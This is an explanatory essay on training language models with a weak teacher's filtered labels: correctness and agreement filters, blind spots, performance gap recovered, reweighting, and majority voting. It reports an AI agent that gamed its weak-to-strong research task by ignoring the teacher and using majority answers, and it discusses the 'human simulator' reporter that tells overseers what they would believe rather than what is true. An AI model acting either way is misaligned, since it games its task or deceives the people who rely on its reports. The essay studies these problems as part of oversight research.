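# Training only on examples a weak teacher gets right: what the selection does, and whether the student inherits the teacher's errors

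## Learning from a teacher that is sometimes wrong

Many methods for training language models take answers from an imperfect source, such as a person, a smaller model, or the model being trained, and then discard the examples the source seems to have gotten wrong. This often helps, but it can also remove a whole kind of question from the training data, because a source that can't do a certain kind of question gets nearly all of them wrong. The trained model may or may not learn to handle those questions anyway.

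The training step is usually supervised fine-tuning. A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals. Developers then collect pairs of a prompt and a good response, and adjust the model's weights to make each response more probable after its prompt. They normally train the model to predict only the responses, not the prompts. The adjustment doesn't depend on whether a response is true, so if the data pair "17 × 24" with the wrong answer 398, training makes 398 more likely.

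A label is the answer paired with a training example. A gold label is the correct answer according to an answer key or another trusted check. A pseudo-label is a model's answer that developers train on as if it were correct. The teacher is whoever or whatever supplies the labels, and the student is the model trained on them.

A teacher can be as crude as two keyword rules. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) consider a teacher that labels a document's sentiment as positive if the text contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A complaint about "an incredible waste of money" gets the wrong label, and a lukewarm review with neither word gets none. A model can also be its own teacher, but it then risks training on its own wrong predictions and fitting them. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation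 Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, calls this confirmation bias.

Some students go on to supervise other models. A judge is a model that has learned to score other models' outputs; the term covers reward models, verifiers and critics. In the standard reward model that Lambert describes, each response to a prompt gets a single number *r*, and the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability that people prefer A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit recorded preferences. Developers can also skip that training and prompt a general language model to compare responses, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. *CompassVerifier* (2025) distinguishes judging with a reference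 answer from judging without one, a difference that will matter later. A trained judge is first the student of whoever labelled its examples and then the teacher of every model it scores, so it can pass mistakes it learned from the labels on to all of those models.

### Why the teacher may be weaker than the student

The teacher is usually the stronger model. Distillation, in Lambert's loose sense of the word, means training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, and the teacher's errors are then a minor problem. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) explains why the reverse case, in which a weaker teacher trains a stronger student, could become the important one. Developers steer today's models largely by rewarding what human raters like, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If a model produces a million lines of intricate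 code, raters cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

Nobody can yet run the experiment with people supervising a vastly superhuman system, so Burns and colleagues use a small model in place of the people. They fine-tune it on gold labels, have it label new examples, and train a much larger student model on those labels. In the most extreme pairings, a teacher at the level of GPT-2 labelled data for GPT-4. A small model's mistakes may not resemble a human expert's, but this setup lets the experimenters hold back the gold labels for the new examples and use them afterwards to check what the student learned.

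In some subjects, people already look like the weaker labeller. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine benchmark questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. On three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and examinations, the physicists reviewed 152 such cases and attributed only four to errors by the model. The other 148 were due to a faulty question, reference solution or grader. Because these are all cases where a strong model disagreed with the official verdict, the proportion is little guide to how often answer keys err in general, but it does show which tends to be right when the two conflict. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) reports a similar pattern in harder, research-style calculations, where several answers from OpenAI's model Astra looked wrong until the experts found subtle errors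 in their own solutions.

### Two filters

When a teacher is sometimes wrong, the natural response is to keep only its good labels. There are two common ways to do this, and they are easy to confuse because both produce a smaller, cleaner-looking dataset, called the kept set.

A correctness filter compares the teacher's answer with a gold label, the answer known to be correct. If the question is "17 × 24", the example stays only if the teacher wrote 408. When the teacher is a model, developers often sample several answers to the same question and train only on those that pass, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert's standard version samples about 10 to 30 answers or more per prompt and checks them with a reward model; an answer key is a stricter check. The self-taught reasoning method STaR repeats this kind of filtering and training in a loop.

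The filter's accuracy depends on the answer key and on the program that compares answers to it. In the physics audit, a rule-based grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same number. Errors like this discard good examples, and a wrong key is worse because it also lets bad ones in.

An agreement filter needs no answer key. For example, a developer samples sixteen answers to a problem, finds that thirteen are 408 and the other three are scattered, and keeps 408 as the label. Or a panel of AI judges votes on which of two responses is better, and the example is kept only if enough of them agree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examines this use of judge panels. Some methods go further and use a model's own majority answer directly as its training signal.

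Agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct, because independent mistakes seldom produce the same wrong number. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an example. An AI agent, whose task was to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak teacher's labels, noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct. It ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. The experimenters disqualified the entry, although the agent's observation about the maths problems was correct.

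A teacher that never reverses the inequality when dividing by a negative number will answer *x* < −3 to −2*x* < 6 all sixteen times, although the correct answer is *x* > −3. The correctness filter drops this example, but the agreement filter gives it a perfect consistency score and keeps it with the wrong label. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) says more generally that voting helps when errors are noisy but reinforces them when the model consistently applies a wrong rule.

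Asking several models does not reliably fix this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, found that models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

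Only a check against a correct answer key establishes that the teacher was right. Agreement is evidence, sometimes strong evidence. Filters are usually judged by purity, the share of kept examples whose labels are correct. A correctness filter with a faultless key guarantees 100% purity. With any other filter or key, purity depends on luck and on how well the filter is designed. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) filters a weak teacher's labels by their predicted chance of being correct, and reached a purity of 98% on general-knowledge questions and 69% on one set of maths problems. Purity doesn't measure which kinds of examples are missing, so a kept set can be 100% pure even if it contains no problems about inequalities.

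### What becomes of the teacher's blind spot

A blind spot is a kind of question that the teacher always or nearly always gets wrong, like the inequalities above. The student may get these questions right despite its teacher's errors, or it may share the blind spot.

The student can end up sharing the teacher's weakness in two ways. If the developers filter nothing, or filter by agreement, the training data contain *x* < −3 as the answer, and the student may fail because it was taught the error. If they filter by correctness, the data contain no inequalities of this kind, and the student may fail because it was taught nothing about them. The test score looks the same either way, but developers need to remove bad labels in the first case and find good ones in the second.

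Lang and colleagues call it pseudolabel correction when the student correctly answers questions it was trained on with wrong labels, and coverage expansion when it correctly answers kinds of questions that were missing from its training data.

The most intuitive explanation for either success, from Burns and colleagues, is that the student already learned about the subject in pretraining. A large model has been trained on many algebra textbooks, and the teacher's labels may only need to bring out what it learned from them. Lang and colleagues add a mechanism that applies when a mislabelled question has many close neighbours with correct labels and the student tends to treat neighbours alike. The student then cannot copy the error without also getting many of the neighbours wrong, which training discourages.

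How much this helps depends on the student. A student that only counts words can reproduce the "incredible" and "horrible" rules exactly, including their errors, and makes no useful predictions on documents that contain neither word. A student that starts from a richer representation of whole sentences is more accurate than the rules on the documents the rules label, and reasonably accurate on the rest.

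The outcome also depends on the kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while preference data from AI models have little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out over many examples, but a habit like never reversing the sign does not, because each instance pushes the student the same way. Such a habit has high error coherence, which is the degree to which labelling errors on different questions push the model in the same direction.

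Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for linear learners trained with squared error as the loss. Such a student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two cases that differ only in whether most of that error lies outside what the student can represent. The student's error is 3 when it does and 6 when it doesn't. These numbers will not carry over to fine-tuning a large network, which is not linear, but the example does undercut the idea that a more capable student must be better at ignoring mistakes, because a more capable student can represent more of them. Burns and colleagues have a similar worry about future models, which will probably understand very well how people behave and may imitate human errors more easily than today's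 students imitate those of a small model.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues measure how far a student gets beyond its teacher using the performance gap recovered, or PGR. They calculate it from three scores on the same test: the teacher's score, the student's score after training on the teacher's labels, and a ceiling, which is the same student model's score after training on gold labels.

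$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the gold-trained ceiling 80%. The gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points and the student has closed 12 of them, so the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. It equals the teacher's score only by coincidence. A student that matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0%, one that reached the ceiling would have 100%, and one that fell to 58% would have −10%. The measure is still in use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, made it the target for a team of AI agents. Because the ceiling requires gold labels, PGR can be calculated only for tasks on which somebody already has the answers.

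Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which resembles PGR but is measured from the student's own score before training instead of from the teacher's score. In one of their runs, the teacher scored 43.1%, the untrained student 65.1%, the student trained on randomly chosen labels from that teacher 69.3%, and the student trained on gold labels 73.8%. Recovery was therefore 48%, while PGR was 85%. The student would have had a PGR of 72% without any training.

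PGR is also an average over the whole test. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and the teacher with 60% makes 15 of its 40 errors on inequalities and the other 25 through scattered slips. One student could gain its 12 points by avoiding slips while still getting all 15 inequalities wrong, and another could gain them by solving 12 of those inequalities. Both have a PGR of 60%, so telling them apart requires scoring the inequalities separately.

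## What a perfect correctness filter does to the training data

If the answer key and the program that checks answers against it are both free of mistakes, every answer in the kept set is correct, giving a purity of 100%. The correctness filter can then change only the mix of questions.

Let *p*(*x*) be the share of questions of kind *x* in the original pool, and *a*(*x*) the chance that the teacher gets a question of that kind right. The filter keeps a question exactly when the teacher is right, so the surviving questions of kind *x* make up a share *p*(*x*)*a*(*x*) of the pool. Adding this up over all kinds gives *A*, the teacher's average accuracy, which is also the fraction of the pool that survives. Dividing the first by the second gives *q*(*x*), the share of kind *x* in the kept set:

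$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{A}, \qquad A = \sum_x p(x)\,a(x)$$

The filter raises a question type's share of the training data if the teacher is more accurate on that type than on average, and lowers it if the teacher is less accurate. The importance of the questions and how much the student could learn from them have no effect.

Take a pool of 1,000 questions, of which 800 are routine, 150 are hard and 50 fall in a blind spot, such as the inequalities that need a reversed sign. On average the filter does this:

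| Kind of question | In the pool | Teacher right | Kept | Share of pool | Share of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 95% | 760 | 80% | 92.7% |
| Hard | 150 | 40% | 60 | 15% | 7.3% |
| Blind spot | 50 | 0% | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 820 | 100% | 100% |

A developer who inspects the 820 kept questions will find no errors and no inequalities. The gap is visible in the discarded questions, which comprise 40 routine questions, 90 hard ones and all 50 inequalities. Testing the student on a random sample of the kept set won't reveal the gap, because the sample has no inequalities either. A bigger pool won't fill it, since the filter would keep about 820,000 of a million questions and still no inequalities.

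### Reweighting and overlap

The standard statistical correction for a sample that over-represents some groups is to weight each example by the inverse of its chance of being included, which here gives a weight of 1/*a*(*x*). Each routine example then counts about 1.05 times and each hard example 2.5 times, so the 60 surviving hard questions count as 150, the number in the original pool. Weighting can't restore the blind-spot questions, because their chance of inclusion is zero and the sample contains none of them.

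The repair requires every kind of question that matters to have some chance of entering the data, so *a*(*x*) must be above zero wherever *p*(*x*) is. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity. The hard questions meet it, but questions in the blind spot don't.

Sampling more answers also keeps more of the hard questions in the training data. If the teacher gets four independent tries at each question and the filter keeps any question with at least one correct answer, each hard question has a 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, chance of being kept, so about 131 of the 150 remain. Extra tries don't help with questions the teacher has no chance of answering correctly.

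In many real blind spots, the teacher's accuracy is probably not exactly zero. If the teacher got 1% of the inequalities right, overlap would technically hold, but with one try per question, the 50 inequalities would yield half a correct example on average. If one did pass the filter, it would get a weight of 100, and the student would learn about inequalities from that single problem.

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, work out a small case that puts a number on this. Each question has a yes-or-no label, and the learner estimates the chance of "yes" separately for every kind of question, so nothing it learns about one kind carries over to another. For a large pool of *N* questions, the expected squared error of its estimate for kind *x* is approximately

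$$\frac{\theta_x(1-\theta_x)}{N\,p(x)\,\pi(x)}$$

where *θ*<sub>*x*</sub> is the true chance of "yes" and *π*(*x*) is the chance that an example of that kind gets selected. Keeping 40% of a kind multiplies its error by 2.5, and keeping 1% multiplies it by 100. If the label never varies, the numerator is zero and a single example is enough for this learner. It still needs that one example.

Even where overlap holds, reweighting the kept examples to restore the original proportions may not be the best use of the data. Kolossov and colleagues prove that in linear regression, such reweighting can do worse than unweighted selection by an arbitrarily large factor. In one of their examples, the inputs are spread evenly over an interval, and the best unweighted rule keeps those farthest from the middle. When each rule keeps half the data, the unweighted rule's error is 76% of the best reweighted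 rule's, and this figure falls towards 44% as the kept share shrinks.

Training on the selected data without reweighting it is safe only if the model that fits that data best also fits the full data best. Otherwise some error remains however much data there is. A student that can represent the truth about every kind of question usually meets this condition for the kinds present in the selected data. A simpler student has to sacrifice accuracy on some kinds for accuracy on others, and training on the selected data will make it favour the routine ones.

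### Questions whose gold labels vary

So far every question has had one right answer, but many judgements don't, such as whether an online comment is insulting. Suppose that for a certain type of comment 70% of experts say "insulting" and 30% say "harmless", that the gold label is the verdict of one expert picked at random, and that the teacher always answers "harmless". The filter keeps a comment only when the gold label is also "harmless", so it keeps about 30 out of 100 such comments. Every kept label matches the gold label, but a student trained on them learns that all experts consider this type of comment harmless, when 70% consider it insulting.

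Reweighting doesn't change the labels. Dividing by *a*(*x*) = 0.3 brings the count back up to 100 comments, all still labeled "harmless".

In general, if experts give answer *y* with probability *g*(*y*) and the teacher independently gives it with probability *t*(*y*), the kept labels follow the product *g*(*y*)*t*(*y*), rescaled to sum to one. So a teacher can distort the labels even if it reproduces the experts' 70/30 split exactly. Such a teacher matches the key 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), and 84% of the kept labels are "insulting" instead of 70%. Only a teacher that gave each answer half the time would preserve the split. The simplest fix is to record all the expert votes and train the student on the proportions.

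*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) examines a similar problem in economics, where a second, related process determines who appears in a sample. For example, a survey records a woman's wage only if she works, and she works only if the wage on offer exceeds the lowest she would accept. Unrecorded factors that raise her wage may therefore also raise her chance of being in the data. A regression on working women alone leaves out a term for the average effect of those factors among these women. As a result, a trait that affects only the decision to work, such as having young children, can appear to affect wages.

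Heckman's remedy is to estimate each person's chance of being in the sample, use it to calculate the missing term, and add that term to the regression. This requires some information about the people who are missing and an assumption about how the unrecorded factors are distributed. A developer who has stored the rejected questions has comparable information and can estimate *a*(*x*), but someone who downloads only the kept set can't. In Heckman's standard case, the correction term grows without limit as the chance of inclusion approaches zero, so for people who almost never appear, the result depends largely on the assumed distribution.

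This kind of bias does not occur when every question has a single fixed answer. The filter then changes how often each question appears but not its label, so the remaining problem is that some kinds of question are missing from the training data.

### Truth or imitation

A student might learn either the rule "say what is true" or the rule "say what the teacher would say" from the kept set. The filter keeps only the examples the teacher gets right, so if the teacher answers each question the same way every time, the two rules make identical predictions on every kept example and differ only on the questions the filter removed.

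Bayes' rule shows what this does to the student's beliefs, treating it as a reasoner that weighs the two rules against each other. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each rule allows for a 5% chance that the label is not the one it predicts. If a teacher error stays in the training data, the imitation rule gave that label a probability of 95% and the truth rule gave it 5%, so the odds in favour of imitation go up by a factor of 19. If the developer replaces the teacher's error with the gold label, the odds go down by a factor of 19. An example on which the teacher was right has probability 95% under both rules and changes nothing. With *e* teacher errors left in and *c* corrected ones,

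$$\frac{P(\text{imitation}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{truth}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{imitation})}{P(\text{truth})}\times 19^{\,e-c}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of examples the teacher got right. If the student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for truth over imitation, three uncorrected errors shift them to about 7 to 1 for imitation. Likewise, three corrected errors shift odds of 1,000 to 1 for imitation to about 7 to 1 for truth. After 820,000 correctly filtered examples, either student's odds are unchanged. A different error allowance would change the factor of 19, but the filtered examples would still support truth and imitation equally.

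The tie covers only mistakes that the teacher makes every time. Filtered data do count against copying its random slips. In the example above, the teacher gets 40% of hard questions right, and some of that may be luck. A rule that reproduced the teacher's answers, slips included, would predict mostly wrong labels on hard questions, but all 60 of the kept labels are right. Each of them favours truth over that rule by a factor of about 2.4 (0.95 against 0.40).

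For unfiltered data, the formula seems to overstate the risk that the student will imitate the teacher's errors. The full pool contains 180 teacher errors, and 19 to the power of 180 would outweigh any starting odds, yet students often do better than the teachers whose raw labels they learned from. One reason is that the formula assumes the student has a rule that predicts all of the teacher's mistakes. A 2025 Bayesian analysis on the forum LessWrong gives an example in which the student has no such rule. The teacher is undecided between two theories of a coin, "always heads" and "always tails", and draws each label afresh from its beliefs, so the labels look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that knows only the same two theories cannot reproduce these labels. The student therefore has to be much stronger than the teacher before imitation is guaranteed.

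The post predicts that a strong enough student, given enough labels, will eventually imitate the teacher, and it suggests reducing the weight of each label. If a label only doubles the odds of the answer it gives, a teacher error favours imitation by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 19, and overturning odds of 1,000 to 1 against imitation takes twelve errors instead of three. This only slows the process, so the post also proposes capping the total influence of the teacher's labels.

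#### The human simulator

The same tie is central to a problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In it, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label only the situations they understand, so the developers train the reporter only on those, which amounts to keeping only the cases the labeller gets right.

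The reporter might be what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which puts the AI's knowledge of the vault into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera so that the video still shows it, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. Both have the same loss on training data without human errors. Any human error in the data favours the simulator, because it can lower its loss by copying the error.

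In the formula, careful labelling can bring *e* down to zero, but *c* is also zero, because nobody can correct people's errors on questions that no person can answer. Christiano and colleagues say that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, *e* must be well below 1 in 10,000. To get there, they suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong, so that the person can abstain. They also suggest finding the few data points that tip the reporter towards simulation, then removing or relabelling them. They think such methods are promising and worry more about the tie, because it remains even when the data are perfect.

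#### What pretraining has to decide

When the data leave the odds unchanged, the outcome depends on the student's prior, which is what it was inclined to do before this training. A language model's prior comes mostly from pretraining and partly from how the network learns.

In ordinary subjects, the student's prior may well favour the truth because, as Burns and colleagues point out, the student has often learned the subject in pretraining. Its prior may then favour the true rule for inequalities over the teacher's version.

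Christiano and colleagues are less confident about their harder cases. If the AI represents the vault in terms very unlike human concepts, translating its knowledge may be more complicated than simulating a person, and training may produce the simulation instead. The LessWrong post adds that if the right answers come from the pretraining text, the model can do roughly as well as the best performance in that text, but no better. It also warns that imitating the weak teacher becomes easier if the text already contains a lot of the teacher's output. These arguments suggest that the prior will be least reliable where many writers share the teacher's mistake. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, warn that a strong model can become confidently wrong in its weak teacher's blind spots.

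The research group EleutherAI similarly describes training on unfiltered weak labels as a conflict between the data, which favour the weak model's rules of thumb, and the student's prior, which favours the truth. A perfect filter removes the evidence for the rules of thumb but adds none for the truth. This is an improvement, but developers still can't tell from the training data which rule the student learned. EleutherAI concludes that somebody has to check, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

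Corrected errors are valuable for this reason, but a correctness filter usually throws them away. If the filter rejected the teacher's answers to 180 questions by comparing them with an answer key, the developer already has the right answers needed to correct those errors. But a key may give a final number without the working that the developer wants to teach, and an automatic test can reject a bad program without supplying a good one.

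It also matters which errors the developer corrects, because the student can learn wrong rules other than "say what the teacher would say". For example, it could learn "say what is true, except about inequalities, where the sign never changes". Any number of corrected geometry problems would be consistent with that rule, so only a corrected inequality is evidence against it. A few corrections from each kind of question the teacher fails on are therefore likely to help more than hundreds from one kind, and much more than another 100,000 examples the teacher got right.

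### Easy or hard examples

A correctness filter also tilts the data towards questions that are easy for the teacher. Several theoretical papers examine whether this kind of tilt is harmful, mostly for simple linear models that can be solved exactly.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) represents each example as a point in a high-dimensional space. The true label depends on which side of a flat boundary the point lies. The teacher's boundary is tilted away from the true one, and the teacher's error rate is the angle between them divided by 180°. A teacher that is off by 18° therefore mislabels 10% of examples. A selector uses a third boundary to choose which examples to keep, treating points near that boundary as hard and points far from it as easy.

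In one version, the selector also rejects any example whose label differs from its own answer. A perfect selector therefore acts as a correctness filter and removes every example the teacher mislabels, all of which lie in the wedge between the teacher's boundary and the true one. The true boundary, the teacher's boundary and any boundary between them classify the remaining 90% of examples correctly, so matching the truth and imitating the teacher fit the filtered data equally well.

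If the filter ignores difficulty and data are unlimited, a linear student trained with squared error learns a boundary exactly halfway between the teacher's and the true one, because the kept examples are symmetrical between the two. Its error rate is 5%, against 10% for a student trained on the teacher's unfiltered labels. That is a PGR of 50%, and the student still gets half of the blind spot wrong. The teacher's boundary separates the kept examples equally well, so the improvement comes from the fitting method.

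Dohmatob and colleagues study selection by difficulty alone, with no check on the labels. They prove that if data are plentiful, the selector is nearly perfect and the kept fraction is fixed, it is best to keep the hardest examples when the labeller is excellent and the easiest when it is poor. This makes sense because a poor labeller's mistakes are concentrated near the boundary, so the hard examples have the worst labels. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where one model supplied both the labels and the difficulty ranking. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had learned from only 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. In the second case, the student came close to one trained on the true labels.

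Dohmatob and colleagues' explanation of results on mathematics is less secure. On AIME, an American school competition, a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen problems scored 56.7%, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3%. On the hardest AIME questions, however, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the model being trained is a strong labeller for typical questions and a weak one for the hardest. But they note that a different, larger model typically wrote the solutions in such datasets. The datasets also differ in more than size, so the theory fits these results only loosely.

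*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) strengthens the earlier case for hard examples. It considers a pool of *P* examples with *N* input dimensions each. If *P* is much larger than *N*, and both the labels and the selector are perfect, the best strategy is to keep only the 2*N* hardest examples. With 40 dimensions, that means 80 examples, however large the pool. For a learner with squared-error loss, the error then shrinks in proportion to *N*/*P* instead of the square root of *N*/*P*, so a pool 100 times larger cuts the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. When data are scarce, it is best to keep a share of the easiest examples if the selector agrees closely with the labeller, and to keep everything if it doesn't.

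These results remove one argument for tilting correctness-filtered data toward easy examples. Easy examples are attractive when hard ones have bad labels, but after a perfect filter the labels on the 60 surviving hard questions are as good as those on the 760 routine ones. If data are plentiful, a developer has reason to give the hard ones more weight. But extra weight cannot bring back examples from the blind spot once the filter has removed them all.

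A selector that works before any labels exist could still reach it, provided it doesn't rely too heavily on the teacher's confidence. Kolossov and colleagues study this situation, using a rough surrogate model to pick unlabelled examples for accurate labelling. Choosing the examples the surrogate is uncertain about works well in many settings, and in an image-classification test it sometimes produced a better model than labelling everything. The surrogate didn't have to be good, since one trained on 1,472 images led to about the same test error as one trained on 14,720. But with many dimensions and little data it can be better to favour easy examples, and taking only the very hardest can fail badly.

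A teacher with a fixed wrong habit may give its wrong answers with high confidence, so the questions in its blind spot look easy. In the example with separate kinds of question, Kolossov and colleagues show that the selector should use the most uncertain probabilities that are still plausible, rather than the surrogate's own. It should then pick examples in proportion to the square root of *θ*(1 − *θ*), where *θ* is the assumed probability of "yes". If the surrogate gives "yes" a 0% chance on some kind of question, a selector that used that figure directly would send none of that kind for labelling. With a margin of five percentage points, that kind gets about 44% as many labels as a kind with a 50% chance of "yes", other things being equal, and if the surrogate was wrong, each of those labels corrects an error.

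## How far agreement can stand in for correctness

Without an answer key, a developer can still put each question to two labellers and keep the example if their answers match. Suppose one labeller is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability *pa*, and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). When both are wrong, their answers coincide with some probability *c*, and the filter then keeps a wrong label. The purity of the kept set is therefore

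$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)\,c}$$

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so *c* is 1. Two labellers who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of such questions, and 84.5% of the labels they agree on are correct. If the answers are numbers and two wrong answers match one time in ten, that share rises to 98.2%.

Agreement is a much less reliable sign of correctness when the labellers share a blind spot. Suppose both always get the same 20% of yes/no questions wrong and make independent errors on the rest. To be right 70% of the time overall, each must be right on 87.5% of the remaining questions. They now agree on 82.5% of questions, compared with 58% if all their errors were independent, so a developer who watched the agreement rate would think the labels had improved, even though only 74.2% of the agreed labels are correct.

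The agreement filter drops only questions outside the blind spot, so blind-spot questions rise from 20% of the pool to 24% of the kept set, where they account for 94% of the errors.

The correlation *ρ* between the labellers' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the labellers always fail together. For two labellers of equal accuracy *p*, the chance that both are wrong is (1 − *p*)² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), and the chance that both are right is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). In the blind-spot example *ρ* is 0.58, and some AI judges have error correlations about that high.

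### Many samples from one model

Repeated samples from one model share all of its systematic errors. Suppose a teacher always gives the same wrong answer on 20% of yes/no questions and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, with independent errors. If the developer labels each question with the most common of sixteen sampled answers, the independent errors almost disappear and the share of correct labels rises to almost 80%, a limit that more samples can't exceed.

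Requiring all sixteen answers to match is much worse. The blind-spot questions always pass, but the teacher gives sixteen correct answers in a row on only 12% of the others, so purity falls to 32%. Requiring two matching answers gives a purity of 74.2%, and in this example each additional required match lowers it.

Real models give inconsistent answers to some of the questions they get wrong, so requiring more agreement usually helps. How much it helps depends on how much more the model's wrong answers vary than its right ones.

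### When agreement guarantees a right answer

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) work out how much agreement would be enough to stand in for correctness. As a developer samples more answers to one question from a model, the share giving the most common answer approaches a fixed value. This value measures how concentrated the answers are and would be the same whichever answer was correct.

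To connect agreement to correctness, they use a number *L* that measures how widely the wrong answers are spread. It is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, divided by the share that give the most common wrong answer. If the model always makes the same mistake, *L* is 1, and if its mistakes split evenly among three answers, *L* is 3. The share of the most common wrong answer is the total wrong share divided by *L*, which can't be more than 1/*L*. So an answer with a share above 1/*L* must be correct.

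With *L* = 3, agreement above a third is enough. Yes/no questions always have *L* = 1, which puts the threshold at 100%, so even unanimous agreement guarantees nothing.

To measure *L*, Khanbayov and Kurban drew charts from known data, so that a program could compute the correct answers, and rendered each chart in eight styles. They then asked three open-weight models that can read images questions about the charts. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, which gives thresholds of 75% and 67%. Between 27% and 31% of these cases had *L* = 1.

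These thresholds are less useful than they look. 1.33 is a median, so a 75% threshold gives no guarantee for up to half of the wrong majorities. Calculating *L* also requires the correct answer, so a developer would have to measure it on questions with known answers and assume that errors are just as spread out on other questions. When the agreement score was in the top tenth of its range, the three models were right 91%, 86% and 92% of the time. High agreement is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, but roughly one in ten of these labels would still be wrong.

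Small samples also make agreement look higher than it is, because the most common answer in a sample is partly a matter of luck. Khanbayov and Kurban give the example of a model that produces four answers with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. With two samples, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, and it averages 67%, which is 17 points too high. With eight samples, it is still 4 points too high. The same effect probably makes the measured values of *L* somewhat too low, since samples of eight answers tend to overstate the share of the most common mistake and miss rare ones.

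Counting how many pairs of samples match avoids this bias. It estimates a different quantity, the chance that two samples agree, which is 34% in this example.

### How often the majority is wrong

On hard problems, the most common answer is often wrong. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, took the most common of sixteen answers to each problem from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That answer was correct on 65.0% of problems in the benchmark MATH-500, 49.4% in the harder AMC set and 19.2% in AIME 2024, the hardest of the three. A developer who used these answers as training labels would get about 81% of the AIME labels wrong.

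Liao and colleagues also had a second model turn each solution into a Python program, and gave the answer extra votes if the program reproduced it. With sixteen samples, this raised the three scores only to 65.5%, 51.5% and 20.8%. The check can only choose among answers the model has already given.

Many of these wrong majorities may be narrow, such as four matching answers out of sixteen, and requiring a minimum majority size could filter them out. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers per problem from two other models and compared the majority's accuracy with its size. Accuracy fell sharply as the majority shrank, so a minimum size raises the share of kept answers that are correct. But at least one of the 64 answers was correct far more often than the majority answer was, so a majority vote can discard many correct answers that the model produces.

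Requiring a minimum level of agreement also removes problems on which the model is unsure, so the remaining examples lean towards easy problems, much as they do with a correctness filter. But it also keeps the model's confident errors. All these models are small, and a leading model would solve most of the same problems. The link between agreement and difficulty is more likely to carry over to stronger models than the percentages are, since stronger models also find some problems hard.

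One way to catch more errors is to vary the question. When Khanbayov and Kurban took the majority over eight drawings of a chart, it was 4.8 to 6.3 points more accurate than the majority over eight samples from one drawing, which hardly improved on a single answer. Changing the plotting software mattered far more than changing colours or fonts. But a model that misreads the chart in every style will still agree with itself. (When they fine-tuned one of the models on its own majority answers, it became less accurate.)

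*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao et al., 2026) varies the model instead. The method samples answers from the model, then from a temporary copy that is less likely to repeat the model's most confident choices. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two rounds. If a wrong answer drops from 60% to 10% while the right one stays at 30%, their scores are 17% and 30%, so the right answer becomes the label. An answer missing from either round scores zero, so the method can't recover a correct answer that the original model never gives.

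### Whether different models make different mistakes

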